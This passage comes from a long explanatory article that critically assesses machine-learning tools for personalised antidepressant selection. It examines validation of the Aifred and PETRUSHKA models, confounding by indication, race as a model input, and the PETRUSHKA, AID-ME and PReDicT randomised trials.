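where Y(a) is the patient's outcome on drug a and Y(b) is the same patient's outcome on drug b. For the 52-year-old man with back pain, it could be his Hamilton score after eight weeks on duloxetine minus his score after the same eight weeks on sertraline. He can only live through those eight weeks once. If he tries sertraline afterwards, he is two months further into his depression, may be recovering anyway, and knows that the first drug disappointed him. Nobody ever observes the individual treatment effect, so no dataset contains the right answers for a model to match.

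Researchers can still score a whole treatment rule, meaning any procedure that turns a patient's characteristics into a recommended drug. In a randomised trial, some patients will by chance have received the drug that the rule would have picked for them. Here is an invented trial with 200 patients:

| | Remitted on drug A | Remitted on drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious patients | 20 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
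| Other patients | 25 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

Suppose the rule recommends drug A for anxious patients and drug B for the others, and patients were assigned one of the two at random. Of the 100 patients who got the recommended drug, 50 remitted. Of the 100 who got the other drug, 40 remitted. Because assignment was random, 50% is a fair estimate of the remission rate if everyone followed the rule. *Integrative Learning of Individualized Treatment Rules from Multiple Studies* (Bian, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls this remission rate the value of the rule. The rule's benefit is its value minus the value of the opposite rule, which here is 10 percentage points.

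If a trial doesn't assign the drugs evenly, patients on the rarer drug have to count for more. The general formula is an average over all patients:

value = average of (outcome × match ÷ probability of receiving that drug)

where match is 1 if the patient received the recommended drug and 0 if not. In the example, each of the 50 matched patients who remitted contributes 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, and 100 ÷ 200 gives 50% again.

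A rule can show a high benefit without personalising anything. If drug B had been better in both groups, the rule "give everyone B" would have easily beaten its opposite. Comparing a rule with giving everyone the best single drug is a more demanding test. In the example, either drug alone gives 45%, so the rule gains 5 points.

In 2014, DeRubeis and colleagues published the Personalized Advantage Index, an early attempt at a score for individual patients. They predicted each patient's result on an antidepressant and on cognitive behavioural therapy, and the index was the difference between the two predictions. Rosenfeld, Benrimoh and colleagues (2019) report in *Big Data Analytics and AI in Mental Healthcare* that 60% of the 154 patients had an index large enough to matter clinically. A sample of 154 is small for such a task, and the index is itself a prediction that needs testing. Researchers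 have since built similar models for other pairs of treatments. Driessen, Efthimiou and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a multivariable prediction model to support personalized selection*, describe recent ones as promising but not yet validated.

One model can have a much higher AUC than another without giving much better recommendations. *Validation of Machine Learning-Based Individualized Treatment for Depressive Disorder* used Taiwanese insurance records to predict treatment failure, defined as a hospital admission for psychiatric illness or self-harm, an emergency visit or a change of treatment. The AUC was 0.627 for the first treatment and 0.751 for the next one after a failure. The study then compared patients who had received the drug the model would have selected with patients who had not. Receiving the model's choice was associated with failure 0.84 times as frequent for the first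 treatment and 0.82 times as frequent for the next, almost the same reduction despite the second model's much higher AUC.

### Confounding by indication

In the Taiwanese records, doctors had decided who got which drug. This can lead to confounding by indication, where drugs that work equally well appear to differ greatly because doctors gave them to different kinds of patients. The researchers tried to correct for this by analysing the records as though they came from a trial.

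Suppose escitalopram and venlafaxine work equally well. On either drug, half of moderately depressed patients and a fifth of severely depressed patients remit. Doctors tend to prescribe venlafaxine to the more severely depressed patients, so 80 of every 100 patients on escitalopram are moderately depressed, but only 20 of every 100 on venlafaxine are. Remission is then 44% on escitalopram and 26% on venlafaxine. A model trained on these records without a severity score would recommend escitalopram for everyone because of this 18-point difference, which comes entirely from how severely depressed each drug's patients were.

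If the records include severity, the model can compare patients who were equally ill, and the difference disappears. But doctors also act on things they don't write down, such as how hopeless a patient sounded or how her mother responded to the drug, and no statistical method can adjust for these unrecorded reasons.

The effect can be large in real data. In the records that Qin and colleagues analysed, patients on paroxetine had Hamilton scores 50% higher on average than patients who stayed on duloxetine 60 mg, which makes paroxetine look like a very poor drug. The researchers explain that doctors often used paroxetine as a rescue treatment for severe cases.

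Randomisation solves this problem because chance determines which drug each patient gets, regardless of how sick they are. The volunteers in a trial may still differ from the patients in a clinic. Randomisation also protects less well if researchers exclude patients who left the trial early, since one drug may have led more of the patients who were doing badly to quit. Pooling patients from different trials, as Aifred's developers did, also loses some of this protection.

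Trials are also usually too small to show whether the difference between two treatments varies from patient to patient. Researchers plan them to detect an average difference, and detecting variation takes many more people.

### The Aifred model on held-out patients

Aifred's developers used only trial data. Benrimoh and colleagues trained the model on 7,350 of their 9,042 patients and refined it on 817. They held back the remaining 875 until the model was final, then had someone who had not developed it test it on them. The AUC was 0.65, the minimum they had set as a target. Their earlier six-drug model had reached 0.7, and they think the drop probably comes from the variables they lost by merging so many trials. For comparison, the invented model that gave every patient the wrong drug had an AUC of 0.66.

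If a forecast of 50% or more counts as predicting remission, the model was right about 60% of the test patients. Predicting that nobody would remit would have been right about 57%. Of the patients whom the model expected to remit, about 55% did. (The paper's table prints 64% here. It seems to have swapped two columns, because 64% doesn't fit the sensitivity and specificity in the same row.)

The calibration is better. When the researchers grouped patients by forecast, the predicted and observed remission rates differed by 3.4 percentage points on average and by 8.7 in the worst group. A physician could reasonably use such a forecast to tell a patient her approximate chance of remission.

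However, the 875 patients were a random tenth of the whole dataset, so they came from the same trials as the training patients, and probably often from the same clinics. The test was therefore not an external validation, which means testing a finished model on patients from places or studies not used to build it.

Benrimoh and colleagues also estimated, in two ways, how many more patients would remit if physicians followed the model. In one, which they call the naive analysis, they averaged each test patient's highest forecast chance of remission among the ten treatments. The average was 54%, compared with an actual remission rate of about 43%.

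This calculation assumes that the forecasts are correct, but the highest of ten forecasts tends to be too high. If all ten treatments gave a 43% chance and each forecast was off at random, typically by 5 points, the highest forecast would still average about 51%. That would look like a gain of almost 8 points, even though the treatments were equally good.

The model's predictions also fit oddly with the patients' actual results. Predicted remission rates for a patient's best and worst treatments differ by 10.8 percentage points on average, so the model predicts about 43% remission if every patient gets the treatment it ranks last. The actual remission rate, on the treatments patients took, was roughly the same. Either most patients took a treatment that the model ranks near the bottom, or its predictions are somewhat too high.

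The other analysis, which the researchers call conservative, uses real outcomes. Among patients who happened to have received the model's first choice, 55.1% remitted, compared with 43.2% overall. This is the right kind of comparison, but the researchers ran it on the training and validation patients, so the model had already learned from most of these people. (The text of the paper calls them testing data at one point, but a note to the table is clear.)

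The model's first choice was escitalopram for all but 15 of the 875 test patients. The conservative analysis therefore comes close to comparing patients on escitalopram with everyone else. A rule of starting every patient on escitalopram would have scored about as well, so the model can't add much to that rule. Benrimoh and colleagues acknowledge that escitalopram is a main reason for the predicted improvement. The escitalopram patients may also have done well partly because of the trials they were in.

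The developers could test whether the rest of the ranking is useful by removing escitalopram from the list and scoring the rule again on patients who took one of the other nine treatments. A good result would be more persuasive than the 12-point gain.

### What PETRUSHKA's forecast error means

Ostinelli and colleagues cross-validated PETRUSHKA by repeatedly training the model on part of the data and testing it on the rest. Its forecasts of symptoms on fluoxetine were off by 4.56 points on average. The researchers don't name the scale, but it is almost certainly the PHQ-9, because they report the error before they describe converting the forecasts to Hamilton scores. An earlier paper on the same model, by Liu, Salanti and colleagues (2022), *Development and validation of a meta-learner for combining statistical and machine learning*, reports an error of 4.52 and names the PHQ-9 as the scale.

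If the model predicts a score of 10, a typical error puts the patient's real score at about 5, which is barely mild depression, or about 15, which is moderately severe. This error is nearly as large as the 5-point change that researchers treat as clinically relevant.

Liu and colleagues had little data for this forecast. Of the 187,757 patients on fluoxetine, only 16,384 had a symptom score recorded at the right time, so the symptom model learned from fewer than one in ten. The score at the start of treatment was missing for 75% of patients and was filled in by imputation, yet it was the most important input. Scrambling it raised the error by about 20%, which was 25 times the effect of scrambling the next most important input, a measure of neighbourhood deprivation. Every patient fills in the questionnaire at the consultation, so the program may do somewhat better in use than it did on these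 records.

The most sophisticated part of the design, which combined a regression with a neural network, reduced the error from 4.63 to 4.52. Liu and colleagues call this improvement clinically insignificant.

The researchers also ran a harder test than a random split. They trained the model on nine of ten English regions, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this with each region left out in turn. The average error was 4.53, ranging from 4.23 in Yorkshire and the Humber to 4.73 in the North East. This is good evidence that the model's accuracy holds across England, but all ten regions share a health service and a database, and everyone in the analysis took fluoxetine.

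The forecast of who would stop fluoxetine was weak, with an AUC of 0.60. Its average predicted probability, 37% to 38%, was close to the actual rate of 37.5%, but a model that gave every patient 37.5% would do just as well on that measure.

None of these figures measures how well the software chooses between drugs. Liu and colleagues state that they did not predict differences between treatments. PETRUSHKA takes those differences from the trials in the second step of its calculation, and Ostinelli and colleagues' paper gives no accuracy figure for that step. An error in the fluoxetine forecast hardly affects the order of the drugs, but an error of one point in the difference between two drugs could easily reverse their order.

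The error of 4.56 points does show how hard it is to get such differences right. If the errors follow a bell curve, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. With that much scatter, a trial needs about 1,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of one point between two drugs. Detecting that the difference is one point larger in women than in men takes about 4,000, because each sex supplies only half the patients, which doubles the variance of its estimate, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles it again. The median trial in PETRUSHKA's data had 279 participants. The 130 trials together had about 40,000, but these were spread over 16 drugs and placebo, so for many pairs of drugs the data can probably show which patients do better on which drug only if the effect is large.

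### Models of antipsychotic response in new trials

The most thorough test of whether such models work on new patients is *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024), which used records from five randomised trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. Two trials covered adults with chronic schizophrenia, and the other three covered adults in a first episode, older adults and teenagers. The analysis included 1,513 patients with a symptom score after four weeks. All five trials used the same symptom scale and collected similar information at the start, so the researchers could run the same model on each. They had registered the study design in 2016.

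The model was a penalised regression, similar to PETRUSHKA's, with 217 inputs, including symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests. It predicted whether a patient would be in remission at four weeks. The researchers measured its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of remitters and the share of non-remitters it identified correctly. Guessing gives a score of 0.50.

| Test patients | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Better than chance |
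|---|---|---|---|
| The same patients the model learned from | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Other patients in the same trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients in a different trial | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients in the fifth trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

The first row shows why a model's results on its own training data are weak evidence that it works. With 217 inputs and a few hundred patients, a model can fit chance patterns in the sample. The second row is the kind of test that most developers report, including Aifred's and PETRUSHKA's. Most of the predictive accuracy that remained in that test is lost in the third row. Pooling four trials should have helped the model learn what they have in common, but it didn't improve the results.

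The study is a hard test for several reasons. Each trial had 99 to 481 patients, which is few for a model with so many inputs, and nobody would expect a model built on data from teenagers to work well in the elderly. Remission ranged from 24% in older adults to 47% in first-episode patients. Balanced accuracy also depends on the cutoff that turns a probability into a yes or a no, so a model could still rank patients correctly in a trial where remission is rarer but score badly.

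Chekroud and colleagues checked some of this and found the same pattern when they predicted the percentage change in symptoms, which needs no cutoff, and when they used random forests, a method that can detect complicated combinations of inputs. Predictions showed little sign of success even between the most similar trials. They beat chance for only three pairs, all involving adult trials, and not consistently under other definitions of the outcome.

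The researchers offer three possible explanations. The patients may differ between trials in ways that the data don't capture. The trials may not have collected important facts, such as social circumstances. Or the outcome may depend on the setting, such as how a trial recruits and treats people. A model built on a single trial can't learn the effect of the setting, because it is the same for everyone in that trial. The researchers suggest testing a model on later patients in the health system where it was built and will be used, though it could still fail elsewhere.

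Chekroud has equity in a mental health company and patent applications on depression treatment, so he has little to gain financially from the conclusion. In PsychiatryOnline's *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance* (2024), he said that models built on small samples had generated undue enthusiasm because of their novelty.

Models have predicted outcomes in new trials better for depression. *Replication of machine learning methods to predict treatment outcome with antidepressant medications* trained models on STAR*D and validated them externally on CAN-BIND-1, a separate Canadian trial, using 100 inputs that both trials had recorded. The AUC was between 0.79 and 0.83 for remission and between 0.64 and 0.70 for response. The remission figures are higher than Aifred's on its own test patients.

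The models did much worse at predicting response than remission. A patient who starts with a low symptom score needs only a small improvement to get below the cutoff for remission, so the starting score alone predicts a good deal about who will remit. Response requires the score to fall by half from wherever it started. Patients in STAR*D's first step took citalopram, and those in CAN-BIND-1 started on escitalopram, the active component of citalopram. A model can do well on data from both trials without any information about how two different antidepressants compare.

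The schizophrenia results give reason to be sceptical of very high figures from a single study. *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder*, a 2026 systematic review, lists models with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.77 for escitalopram and nortriptyline, and one that was 91% accurate for sertraline, 86.8% for bupropion and 95.4% for placebo. That model's best result is for placebo, so it is evidently predicting something other than how a drug works. Until other researchers repeat such a result in patients from another study, a prescriber has little reason to rely on it.

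### Predicting differences between drugs

Recent studies have estimated the differences between drugs directly. Brantner, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Precision Mental Health*, combined four randomised trials that had included both duloxetine and vortioxetine. In each trial, they estimated how much better one drug was than the other for patients with given characteristics. From these estimates they calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the difference should fall for similar patients in a new setting. They did this for a set of patient profiles from the Duke health system in North Carolina.

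A prediction interval can be much wider than the usual confidence interval because it allows for differences between places. Suppose the four trials put duloxetine's advantage for 60-year-old women at 0, 1, 2 and 3 points. The average is 1.5, but by the usual formula the prediction interval for a fifth place runs from about −5 to 8. Few programs show physicians this uncertainty, although physicians use them to treat patients in clinics that weren't in the trials.

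Brantner and colleagues found no strong evidence that the difference between the drugs varied from patient to patient, except possibly with age. In an earlier analysis of these trials, some of the same researchers had found a somewhat larger difference in older people but called the variation minimal at most. An analysis of four trials could easily miss modest variation between patients. Still, a physician choosing between these two drugs currently has no good reason to prefer a personalised estimate to the trials' average result.

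Bian and colleagues report a more encouraging result from two trials that share only one treatment, sertraline. EMBARC compared it with placebo, and iSPOT-D compared it with venlafaxine. The researchers' method learns a treatment rule for each trial and applies a penalty when one rule favors sertraline for a kind of patient and the other doesn't. If the iSPOT-D data suggest that certain patients do better on venlafaxine than on sertraline, for example, the EMBARC rule becomes less likely to recommend sertraline for them. Cross-validation sets the size of the penalty, so the penalty shrinks towards zero if the other trial doesn't help.

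Rules learned from each trial separately did better than giving everyone the same treatment, and rules learned from both trials together did better still. Aifred's figures don't include this comparison. However, the researchers tested the rules on the same two trials, and Chekroud and colleagues' results show how much performance can drop in a new trial. Also, one of the two choices was between a drug and placebo, which prescribers don't normally face.

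Switching drugs is harder to study because patients switch for reasons such as a poor response or side effects. Qin and colleagues studied 836 patients from an Eli Lilly trial programme. They used data from each visit to predict the Hamilton score at the next, which gave them 6,430 pairs of visits. They compared eight methods on six regimens of duloxetine, venlafaxine and paroxetine.

The best method was a causal forest, which grows many decision trees that split patients into groups so that the difference between treatments varies as much as possible from group to group. It uses half the data to choose the groups and the other half to estimate the differences, to avoid fitting noise. Its predictions were off by 3.04 Hamilton points on average, compared with about 15 for the worst method. These errors are for the drug each patient actually took.

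The researchers checked their estimated differences between drugs against the raw differences between groups of patients because they had no better benchmark. They acknowledge that these raw differences reflect selection bias, so a method can do well on this check by reproducing the confounding. Their main clinical finding is still believable. Raw comparisons greatly exaggerated the benefit of switching, which was modest after adjustment. Higher doses usually helped, but some patients seemed to do better on a less intensive regimen. The researchers present these as ideas to test in future patients.

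Driessen and colleagues plan a larger project that will collect individual patient records from trials of antidepressants and four kinds of psychotherapy. They note that single characteristics have only small effects on which treatment works best, and hope a combination will predict this better. But their model will treat all antidepressants as one treatment, so it may help a patient choose between medication and therapy but not between drugs such as sertraline and duloxetine.

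### Race as an input

A model can also work well for most patients and badly for a minority. Benrimoh and colleagues checked whether the Aifred model underestimated remission rates by more than 5 percentage points for any age, sex or race group, and found that it did not for any group with more than a few patients. The test set included only 57 people of African descent. In a group that small, an observed remission rate of around 43% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, so the check could miss a substantial error. The check also tested only the model's forecasts, not the choice of drug.

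The George Mason University study, by Alemi, Lybarger and colleagues (2026), looked at the choice of drug more directly. The models made for African American patients did better than the general ones. In Technology Networks' *One-Size-Fits-All AI Mental Health Treatment Found To Show Racial Bias*, Vladimir Cardenas, a member of the team, concludes that clinical software shouldn't rely solely on patterns from the general population when advising on African American patients.

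It is reasonable to worry about a model trained mostly on white patients, because removing race from the inputs doesn't change which patients it was trained on. Race and circumstances affect whether people stay on a drug. In Liu and colleagues' English data, ethnicity was the strongest predictor of who would stop fluoxetine, followed by neighbourhood deprivation.

The case for using race itself as an input is less clear. Alemi and colleagues counted a treatment as a failure if the patient stopped the drug, and people stop for many reasons. If African American patients stopped a certain drug more often because it cost more, or because nobody followed them up after prescribing it, a race-specific model would recommend it to them less. These patients could then miss out on a good drug because of a problem with their care. Confounding by indication makes this worse if doctors have prescribed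 differently to black and white patients with the same symptoms.

Race is also a crude stand-in for the social causes the researchers think are responsible. A wealthy black lawyer with an excellent psychiatrist would get the same adjustment as a black patient with neither money nor a regular doctor. In 2021, two American kidney organisations recommended removing race from the standard equation for estimating kidney function, partly because race is a social category and not a biological one.

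The study can't show whether race itself produced the improvement, because its specific models, unlike the general ones, included both the patient's race and other factors particularly relevant to African American patients. Those other factors might account for all of the improvement. A more informative test would give one model the patient's income, insurance, distance from the clinic and past access to care, and then check whether adding race still improved its choice of drug. If it didn't, developers could leave race out without harming anyone. If it did, the data would still lack something that matters to these patients, and using race might be better than ignoring the problem until somebody identifies the missing factor.

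## Randomised trials of tools that use clinical information

Trials that randomly assign patients or physicians to use a program or not avoid most of the problems of tests on past patients. But they measure the combined effect of everything that differs between the groups. For PETRUSHKA, that includes the ranking, the questions about side effects, the conversation that follows, and the patient's knowledge that a computer helped choose the drug. The tool can therefore do well in a trial even if its model contributes nothing.

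### The PETRUSHKA trial

*A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder* (Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues, March 2026) reports a trial that randomised 540 adults at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the UK. Twenty were found to be ineligible, and the main analysis covers 493 of the remaining 520. Their median age was 35, and their average PHQ-9 score of 16.6 indicates moderately severe depression. In one group, patient and clinician chose the drug using the decision-support system, PETRUSHKA, while in the other the clinician prescribed as usual. The main outcome was whether the patient stopped the prescribed drug, for any reason, within eight weeks.

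| Outcome | PETRUSHKA | Usual care | Adjusted comparison (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped the drug by 8 weeks | 41 of 241 (17%) | 69 of 252 (27%) | Relative risk 0.62 (0.44 to 0.88) |
| Stopped by 8 weeks because of adverse events | 22 of 241 (9%) | 39 of 252 (16%) | Relative risk 0.59 (0.36 to 0.97) |
| Average PHQ-9 score at 24 weeks | 7.1 (129 patients) | 9.2 (129 patients) | Difference −1.92 (−3.06 to −0.78) |
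| Average GAD-7 score at 24 weeks | 4.6 (133 patients) | 5.8 (126 patients) | Difference −1.39 (−2.26 to −0.52) |

After eight weeks, about one more patient in ten was still taking the first drug with the tool than with usual care. Adverse events accounted for 17 of the 28 additional patients who stopped under usual care. Psychiatric Times reports that 15 patients in the PETRUSHKA group and 27 in the usual-care group had switched to another antidepressant by eight weeks.

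This result is fairly solid, but the main analysis leaves out 30 of the 271 patients assigned to PETRUSHKA and 17 of the 269 assigned to usual care. Some of these were the ineligible patients. If all 47 had stopped their drug, the rates of stopping would be 26% with PETRUSHKA and 32% with usual care, a gap that chance could easily produce (P is about 0.14). That assumption is harsh and probably far from what happened, but the imbalance makes the result a little less secure than one would judge from the published P value of 0.007.

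A bigger concern is that everyone knew who had used the tool. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Choosing the right antidepressant for people with unipolar depression* (2022), specifies that staff would tell patients their group. Patients and clinicians also decided when to stop a drug, so people who knew the allocation partly determined the main outcome. A patient who has just chosen her own drug may tolerate a week of nausea that would lead another patient to stop.

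The researchers did not run a double-blind trial because they considered it unethical. A sham tool would have recommended drugs at random, they said, which could have harmed patients (quoted in Gratzer, 2026, in *From the Editor*, a weekly review of psychiatric research). But a sham tool could instead show every patient the drugs that do best on average, which is hardly worse than usual care. The Oxford group seems to have found its own solution, since Cipriani says in HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD* that the next trial will be double-blind.

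The trial probably made the tool look less effective than it is, because the researchers randomised individual patients and the same GP could treat patients in both groups. A GP who had seen PETRUSHKA suggest vortioxetine several times might start prescribing it to usual-care patients too, which would narrow the difference between the groups.

### Symptoms at 8 and 24 weeks

At eight weeks, the two groups reported about the same levels of depression and anxiety. If staying on a drug lowers a patient's PHQ-9 score by 5 points compared with stopping it, then keeping ten more patients in every hundred on their drug lowers the group's average by only half a point. A trial of this size could easily miss a difference that small.

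The same arithmetic makes the 24-week result harder to explain. For ten extra patients in every hundred to lower the average by 1.9 points, each would have to improve by 19 points, which is more than the average patient's score at the start. So unless the gap between the groups in how many patients were taking a drug had grown enormously by then, more patients staying on their drug can't account for the difference in symptoms. Either patients who would have stayed on their drug anyway also did better, perhaps because it suited them more, or the difference isn't real.

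There are two reasons to suspect that the difference in PHQ-9 scores at 24 weeks isn't real, or is smaller than reported. First, fewer than half of the patients in each group supplied a score at 24 weeks. If the missing patients did equally well in both groups, the difference across all patients would be about 0.9 points. If the missing PETRUSHKA patients did 2 points worse than the missing usual-care patients, there would be almost no difference. Second, *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (Psychiatric News Alert, 2026) reports that assessors who didn't know the patients' groups found no significant difference in symptoms at 8 or 24 weeks. Patients complete the PHQ-9 themselves, and those who believe that a computer has found the right drug for them may rate themselves as better.

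Cipriani and colleagues warn at the end of their abstract that the findings are less certain because the trial wasn't double-blind and many measurements were missing. The University of Oxford announcement mentions neither problem. It calls the tool's potential impact "transformational" and says the findings provide strong evidence for tools of this kind. There is reasonably good evidence that patients stay on their drug longer, but weak evidence that they are less depressed.

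### Whether a different default drug would have done as well

The two groups received very different drugs. With PETRUSHKA, 29% of patients received mirtazapine, 28% escitalopram and 24% vortioxetine. Under usual care, 52% received sertraline, 15% citalopram and 9% fluoxetine. The tool may have helped simply because fewer patients were started on sertraline. If so, a clinic could get the same benefit by telling its doctors to start with a different drug.

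The way PETRUSHKA works makes this plausible, because the discontinuation third of its score favours the same drugs for every patient.

However, the known differences between these drugs look too small to produce the result. Going from 27% to 17% requires an odds ratio of about 0.54. In the head-to-head trials covered by the 2018 review of 21 antidepressants, sertraline, citalopram, fluoxetine, escitalopram and vortioxetine were all among the drugs that patients were less likely to stop taking. A GP who switched every patient from sertraline to escitalopram would have little reason to expect a third fewer to stop.

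No single default drug could match the PETRUSHKA group's prescriptions, which were split almost evenly among three drugs. A better comparison would be a printed card that lists mirtazapine, escitalopram and vortioxetine with the main side effects of each, from which the patient chooses. Someone who dreads gaining weight would probably avoid mirtazapine. The card uses no prediction model, but it includes the change in which drugs are prescribed, the patient's preferences and a shared decision. If the card did as well as PETRUSHKA in a trial, clinics could do without the software.

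In his editorial on the trial, "Picking antidepressants—patient preferences beat biomarkers", Gregory Simon supports choosing drugs by patient preference because asking about preferences costs little and doesn't delay treatment. Gratzer also wonders whether the real lesson is the familiar one that patients do better when they have a say. They may well be right, but the trial didn't test preferences separately. That would need a larger study, which could have a factorial design, as Cipriani suggested to HCPLive. Researchers would assign patients to one of four groups: predictions and preference questions, predictions only, preference questions only, or neither. Comparing the groups would show how much each part contributes.

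### What the trial means for a psychiatrist

A psychiatrist can learn much less from the trial than a GP can, because psychiatrists treated few of its patients. Psychiatric Times reports that in primary care, 36 of 226 patients stopped their drug with PETRUSHKA and 66 of 234 stopped under usual care. Subtracting these from the trial's totals leaves 33 patients treated by psychiatrists, of whom 5 of 15 stopped with PETRUSHKA and 3 of 18 stopped under usual care.

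In these small numbers, the risk of stopping is twice as high with PETRUSHKA, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.6 to 7, so the tool could be anything from quite helpful to very harmful when psychiatrists use it. A rough calculation gives about a 6% chance of seeing such a large difference between the two settings if the tool worked equally well in both. This is only weak evidence that it works less well for psychiatrists.

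The effect of the setting also can't be separated from the effect of the country. The psychiatric patients were in Canada, and the primary care patients were in Brazil and the UK. Ostinelli and colleagues had planned a single Canadian site, the Centre for Addiction and Mental Health in Toronto, so something about that hospital or its patients could explain the difference.

The researchers think psychiatrists know a wider range of antidepressants and can already tailor the choice to the patient. Simon makes the same point, especially about newer drugs, and adds that specialists' patients may be more motivated to keep taking their medicine. Both explanations are reasonable. If usual care in Toronto did not put half the patients on sertraline, the tool had less room to improve on it.

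In HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Persistence in MDD, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD*, Cipriani says that for doctors without psychiatric training, using the tool is much better than relying on clinical judgement. The trial doesn't quite support this, because it compared doctors who had the tool with doctors who didn't, and those with the tool still used their judgement and could exclude drugs before the program ranked the rest.

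Many of a psychiatrist's patients could not have joined the trial. According to the ISRCTN registry, the researchers excluded anyone who had taken an antidepressant in the previous four weeks or had tried two or more at an adequate dose in the current episode. They also excluded people with a current or past diagnosis of bipolar disorder, psychosis, post-traumatic stress disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder, ADHD, an eating disorder, or alcohol or substance use disorder, as well as pregnant women and patients with suicidal plans.

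### AID-ME

The trial of Aifred's system found a more striking effect, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Benrimoh and colleagues randomised 47 clinicians at nine sites in Canada and the United States, 25 to use the system and 22 to a control group. They randomised clinicians rather than patients so that no clinician would apply habits learned from the system to control patients. The control clinicians were trained in the same guideline and received their patients' questionnaire scores, so this was a tougher comparison than usual care. Neither the patients nor the raters who scored their depression knew which group a patient was in, which is an advantage over the PETRUSHKA trial.

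Only 27 of the clinicians recruited any patients. The money ran out after delays during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the trial stopped early with 74 eligible patients. The analysis covers the 61 who had at least two depression ratings. At their last rating, 12 of the 42 patients in the Aifred group (29%) were in remission, compared with none of the 19 in the control group. Chance alone would divide the remissions at least this unevenly about 1.2% of the time (Fisher's exact test, P = 0.012).

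The result depends heavily on the absence of remissions in the control group. The researchers cite two studies of similar patients in which about 10% remitted. If the true rate in the control group was 10%, a sample of 19 would include no remissions 13.5% of the time by chance. With one remission in the control group, the P value would have been 0.047. With two, which is about what a 10% rate predicts, it would have been 0.19, which is not statistically significant.

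The other outcomes also favoured the Aifred group. In that group, 40% of patients responded, compared with 16% in the control group (P = 0.06), and the average MADRS score fell by 12.0 points, compared with 4.9 (P = 0.05). These differences are large, but they come from the same 61 patients and their statistical significance is borderline, so they add little independent support.

The main test also treats the patients as independent of each other, although the researchers randomised clinicians. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, because some clinicians are better than others or see sicker people. The usual correction divides the number of patients by

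design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of patients per clinician and the ICC (intraclass correlation) measures how similar one clinician's patients are. In the Aifred group, 16 clinicians recruited patients, or about 2.6 analysed patients each. With an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 1.16, and the 42 patients carry as much information as about 36 independent ones. The correction is modest because each clinician had so few patients, though it would be larger if one or two clinicians had recruited most of them.

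I would worry more about how patients entered the trial.

Clinicians knew which group they were in when they recruited patients. Those with the system recruited 53 patients, and the control clinicians recruited 21. The researchers acknowledge that clinicians with the new tool may have been more motivated, which could have improved their care. These clinicians may also have picked patients who seemed likely to do well with the tool, although the Aifred patients were slightly more depressed at the start.

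Dropouts are less of a problem. If all 13 patients without a second rating count as not in remission, the remission rates become 12 of 53 and 0 of 21, and the P value rises only to 0.015.

Aifred Health helped to design, supervise and fund the trial. Benrimoh and many of his co-authors were its employees or shareholders, and the protocol and supplementary material are available only on request. The result may still be right, but the paper calls for larger trials by independent investigators. Until someone runs one, AID-ME justifies further study of the system but is weak grounds for buying it.

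### Testing a tool and testing its model

Even if the benefit in AID-ME is real, the neural network may not have produced it, because the system also includes questionnaires and a set of guideline rules. The system logged what clinicians in the Aifred group opened at each visit.

| Visit | Opened the system | Opened the guideline rules | Opened the model's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 88% | 69% | 67% |
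| Week 2 | 80% | 80% | 7% |
| Weeks 4–6 | 74% | 74% | 0% |
| Week 8 | 71% | 68% | 3% |
| Week 12 | 56% | 47% | 0% |

About two thirds of the clinicians looked at the predictions at the first visit, and almost none did at later visits. The developers intended this, because the model only helps with the first choice of drug. A good first choice could still benefit a patient for all 12 weeks, so low use at later visits doesn't rule out a benefit from the model.

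But most clinicians kept opening the guideline rules up to week 8. The rules applied the guideline to the patient's latest scores, while the control clinicians had a copy of the guideline and had to apply it themselves. The model had ranked escitalopram first for nearly every patient in its developers' own test, so it probably mainly suggested a drug that many psychiatrists would have considered anyway. The guideline rules seem at least as likely as the model to explain the benefit. This would also fit the STAR*D investigators' view that adequate doses and regular monitoring matter more than the particular drug.

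Benrimoh and colleagues agree that future work should identify which parts of the system are responsible. Researchers could do this by giving every clinician the system and hiding its percentage predictions from half of them, but the trial would have to be far bigger. If 30% of patients remit without the predictions and 35% with them, researchers need about 1,400 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if they randomise clinicians rather than patients. Developers have little commercial reason to pay for this, since a disappointing result would take away the product's main selling point.

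### PReDicT

An earlier and larger trial shows how the expected benefit of an algorithm's predictions can fail to reach patients. In *The clinical effectiveness of using a predictive algorithm to guide antidepressant treatment*, Browning, Bilderbeck and colleagues (2021) randomised 913 patients in five European countries, most of them in primary care. The doctor chose the first drug, an SSRI (the class that includes sertraline and citalopram). After one week, the algorithm, called the PReDicT test, predicted whether the drug would work.

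The test predicted whether the drug would work from changes in patients' symptoms and in how they read facial expressions. Patients saw each face for half a second and named the emotion, which was shown at varying intensity. People with depression tend to see ambiguous faces as less happy, and antidepressants start to shift this bias within days, well before mood improves. If the algorithm predicted that the drug would fail, it prompted the doctor to consider a higher dose, another drug or an additional one. Those patients repeated the test a week later.

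After eight weeks, 55.9% of patients in the PReDicT group had responded, compared with 51.8% under usual care (odds ratio 1.18, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.56), so the trial didn't show a benefit on its main outcome. Remission rates were also nearly equal. Anxiety fell slightly more in the PReDicT group, by 0.68 points on the GAD-7, and daily functioning was better at 24 weeks but not at 48. These two differences are weak evidence that the test works, because they were among 14 comparisons in the paper and both patients and doctors could tell which group the patients were in.

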